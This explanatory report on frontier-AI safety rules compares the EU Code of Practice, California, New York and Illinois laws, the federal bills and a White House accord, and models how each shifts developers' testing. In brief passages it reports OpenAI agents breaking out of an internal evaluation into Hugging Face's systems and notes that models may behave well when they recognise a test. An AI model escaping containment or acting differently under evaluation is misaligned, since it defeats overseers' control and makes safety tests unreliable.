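In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had no published criteria to prepare for. With written rules, a developer can know in advance what to test and when a government may stop a release. By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed such rules for the most capable models, but none of these rules requires official approval before a launch. Congress had several bills before it but had passed none.

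### Europe's duty to test and report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The American state laws start at 10²⁶ and so cover fewer models, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the Act's duties. Signing it is voluntary but gives a developer a simpler way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

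Under that chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then examines each model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyber attacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also consider other systemic risks and do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer records the results in a model report, along with its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

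The developer sends this report to the Commission's AI Office by the day it puts the model on the market, or in some cases sends an interim version and completes it within 15 working days. The office doesn't have to answer before the launch, and the developer decides whether the model meets the limits the developer set. The rule therefore requires developers to test and report, but not to get approval before release.

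The Commission can act after a model is released, but it does not approve models beforehand. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code's requirement for open-ended testing is unusual among the rules in this section, because it makes developers spend some effort looking for faults that nobody has listed. The Code also has no fixed set of questions for a model to pass, so developers have less room to fit their models to the test than carmakers had under the old European driving cycle. But the developer usually chooses and pays its outside evaluators, as carmakers do with their technical services.

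### State laws that hold developers to their own plans

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state bill on catastrophic AI risks to become law, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish the results of their safety assessments before releasing a new or substantially changed model. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That is less than 0.2 per cent of these developers' annual revenue.

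SB 53 prescribes no particular tests. The developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for false statements about whether it follows that framework. This gives the developer a reason to promise little. If one company promises 200 hours of outside testing for biological risks and delivers 150, while a competitor promises "appropriate" testing and delivers 50, only the first has clearly broken its promise. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on whistleblowers, news reports and its attorney general's suspicions.

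New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028. A compliance auditor can confirm, without testing the model, that the developer ran a promised test. Developers will need better records for these audits, but they will also find it harder to skip a promised test close to launch, which was a common temptation at Daihatsu.

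Bolder state proposals have failed. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the approaches that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did. If so, the laws mainly prevent companies from doing less than before.

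The evidence so far covers documents more than testing. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 largely as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It concludes that, a year after the law passed, California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats how much detail a framework must include as an important choice for the state. One contributor to the report has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the developers' reports.

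On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the three states' requirements, Mondaq reports. Covering all three states in one document saves work, but the document doesn't show whether OpenAI added any tests.

The definition of an incident also affects where a company looks for problems. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but physically hurt no one. OpenAI has since asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a rule would move effort to the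 weeks before release, when this breach happened.

California may soon go further. In September Newsom signed laws that set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of AI auditors. On 18 November he released expert recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under these proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The auditors' independence remains a problem. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they judge.

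### Who could stop a release under the federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on the model by the time of release, including any risk assessments and their results. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*, or verifier. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies are in this top tier.

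The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would let the verifier see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond. These reports are not tied to launches, so a company could release a model between two of them. The government could order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial change to a model.

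The verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix. It may therefore recommend too many corrections, and the developer would spend time answering all of them. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the developer also has a reason to put effort into documenting benefits.

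The bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, but it doesn't give developers the same protection. Developers would therefore keep a legal motive to look for faults the verifier ignores. The *Riegel* ruling weakened this kind of motive for makers of medical devices.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew the final order on a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that no federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. That would probably rule out using export controls the way the Commerce Department did in June.

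Anthropic has circulated a competing draft. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes similar damage thresholds but gives the final decision to a judge. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would create a duty of care, meaning that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They published no text, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account based on unnamed sources. The three proposals compare as follows:

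| | FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer; a licensed verifier assesses the largest firms | Disputed; Klobuchar wants government experts to take part | The developer; registered evaluators, whom it may pay |
| Who can block a release | The commerce secretary | The government, subject to challenge in court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
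| Threshold | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Certain models judged unsafe; no published figure | The same figures, if the risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or loss of control |
| Do the developer's own data count? | Yes, and the verifier can check them | Probably | Yes, alongside outside evaluation |

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that, under the Senate draft, the commerce secretary could request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. That proof would presumably include the developers' own test results.

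Anthropic's draft would require the government to get a judge's order before it could stop a model. The draft would also bar every other agency from suspending one. Anthropic lost its best models for nearly three weeks in June, so it has an obvious interest in both provisions, but they would also protect its competitors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

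None of the three would require consent before every launch. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes much closer. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to check whether the model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, a default similar to the one in American drug law until 1962.

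Before a release review, a developer can also use a dangerous model internally for months. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November and proposed risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His proposals would require safety work earlier in development, when it may be easier to change plans.

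The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, unless the incident occurred in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test, on a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill would give developers little new reason to secure their test environments.

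The prospects of all these bills changed in the autumn. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses, which they take over in January 2027. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Obernolte hadn't endorsed her changes when the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) came out. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties in these areas, including the tests that California is considering.

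### A one-page accord

President Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the pact behind his call for "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers the companies promised: internal controls on dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work.

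The accord doesn't require anyone to delay a launch. Its promises would become law "over time", if at all. Its most likely effect on testing comes from the board committee, because directors who receive an auditor's written warning can't later claim ignorance in court.

On 4 October Trump announced a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. The group is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be 1 February 2027. Until then, a company can't know whether the administration will support any of the requirements now proposed in Congress.

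### Predicted shifts in testing

The figures below are predictions from the two-risk model, not measurements. A firm again has 100 hours, and a fault that reaches customers costs it 10. R is now the catastrophic risks that the rules name, and U is everything else, such as false medical advice. Each rule is assumed to take 10 of the firm's hours for paperwork. The chance *d* that an outsider catches an R fault and the cost *D* of the resulting delay are guesses based on how each rule works.

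| Rule | d | D | Hours on R | Hours on U | R faults released | U faults released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | – | 50 | 50 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| State reports and audits, White House Accord | 0 | – | 45 | 45 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| EU Code of Practice | 0.4 | 5 | 39 | 51 | 0.109 | 0.145 |
| Anthropic's draft | 0.02 | 100 | 49 | 41 | 0.147 | 0.177 |
| FRONTIER Act | 0.05 | 100 | 54 | 36 | 0.128 | 0.196 |
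| American AI Security Act | 0.4 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 0.073 | 0.218 |

The Senate draft is not in the table because its effect depends on who would do the testing, which is undecided. If government testers were involved before release, the draft would resemble the American AI Security Act. Otherwise, it would resemble the FRONTIER Act.

Reporting rules are harmful in the model only because it assumes that documents have no value. In practice, a published report lets customers and competitors notice when a developer has tested too little, and these companies can easily afford staff to write it. The more useful prediction is that reporting rules will barely change the mix of risks tested. For Europe, the model predicts that developers will substitute outside evaluation for some of their own testing, since outside evaluators catch faults without delaying the launch for long. This effect should be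 small because the Code requires developers to run thorough evaluations of their own.

Proposals that could block a release shift testing hours towards catastrophic risks, and the strongest proposal shifts the most. Under the American AI Security Act, R faults fall by half and U faults rise by about half, so the total hardly changes. This is worthwhile if an R fault could kill thousands of people and a U fault gives someone a wrong dosage, but not if officials have listed the wrong dangers. A company could avoid much of the rise in U faults by hiring more testers.

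From 2028, the Illinois audits may allow a partial check of how required review changes developers' own testing. Researchers could compare how many tests developers just above and just below the size threshold report before and after the audits begin. Both groups will be tiny, and the smaller developers may copy the larger ones.

### Whether drug approval is a good model for AI

Some people want to go beyond these bills and create an agency that approves AI models as the FDA approves drugs. Daniel Carpenter, who had earlier modelled drug approval with Michael Ting, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results. They found four ways it fits advanced AI poorly.

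A drug is a fixed molecule for a stated use, while a model changes with every update and customers use it for thousands of purposes. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms of AI, which makes it hard to say what an experiment should measure. Some of the risks can spread to people who never used the product. Many parties share the work of building and adapting a model, so it isn't obvious which of them should need the licence. Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of requiring approval later, and thought that better testing methods and experience with other rules could overcome some of these problems.

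A supporter of approval could reply that uncertainty is a reason to hold a product back and start with a limited trial, as Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. The FDA also worked out its phases of testing only after the 1962 law. Supporters could also point out that makers of the riskiest medical devices already need permission for design changes that affect safety, and that the American AI Security Act would apply the same principle to substantially modified models.

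This reply answers some objections better than others. A limited trial can't contain a model that someone steals or that escapes during training, and it may miss a danger if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Requiring permission for each change would also delay software that a company updates every few weeks much more than it delays a catheter. The strongest objection is that regulators lack a good experiment. The FDA can refuse a heart drug because researchers can count deaths in a trial, whereas the American and British institutes got opposite results when they compared o1's hacking skills with those of other models. If a licence depended on tests like these, developers would have a strong reason to improve their scores whether or not the scores measured the danger. Requiring developers only to test and report does less damage when the tests are poor, but it leaves the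 decision to release with the company that profits from it.
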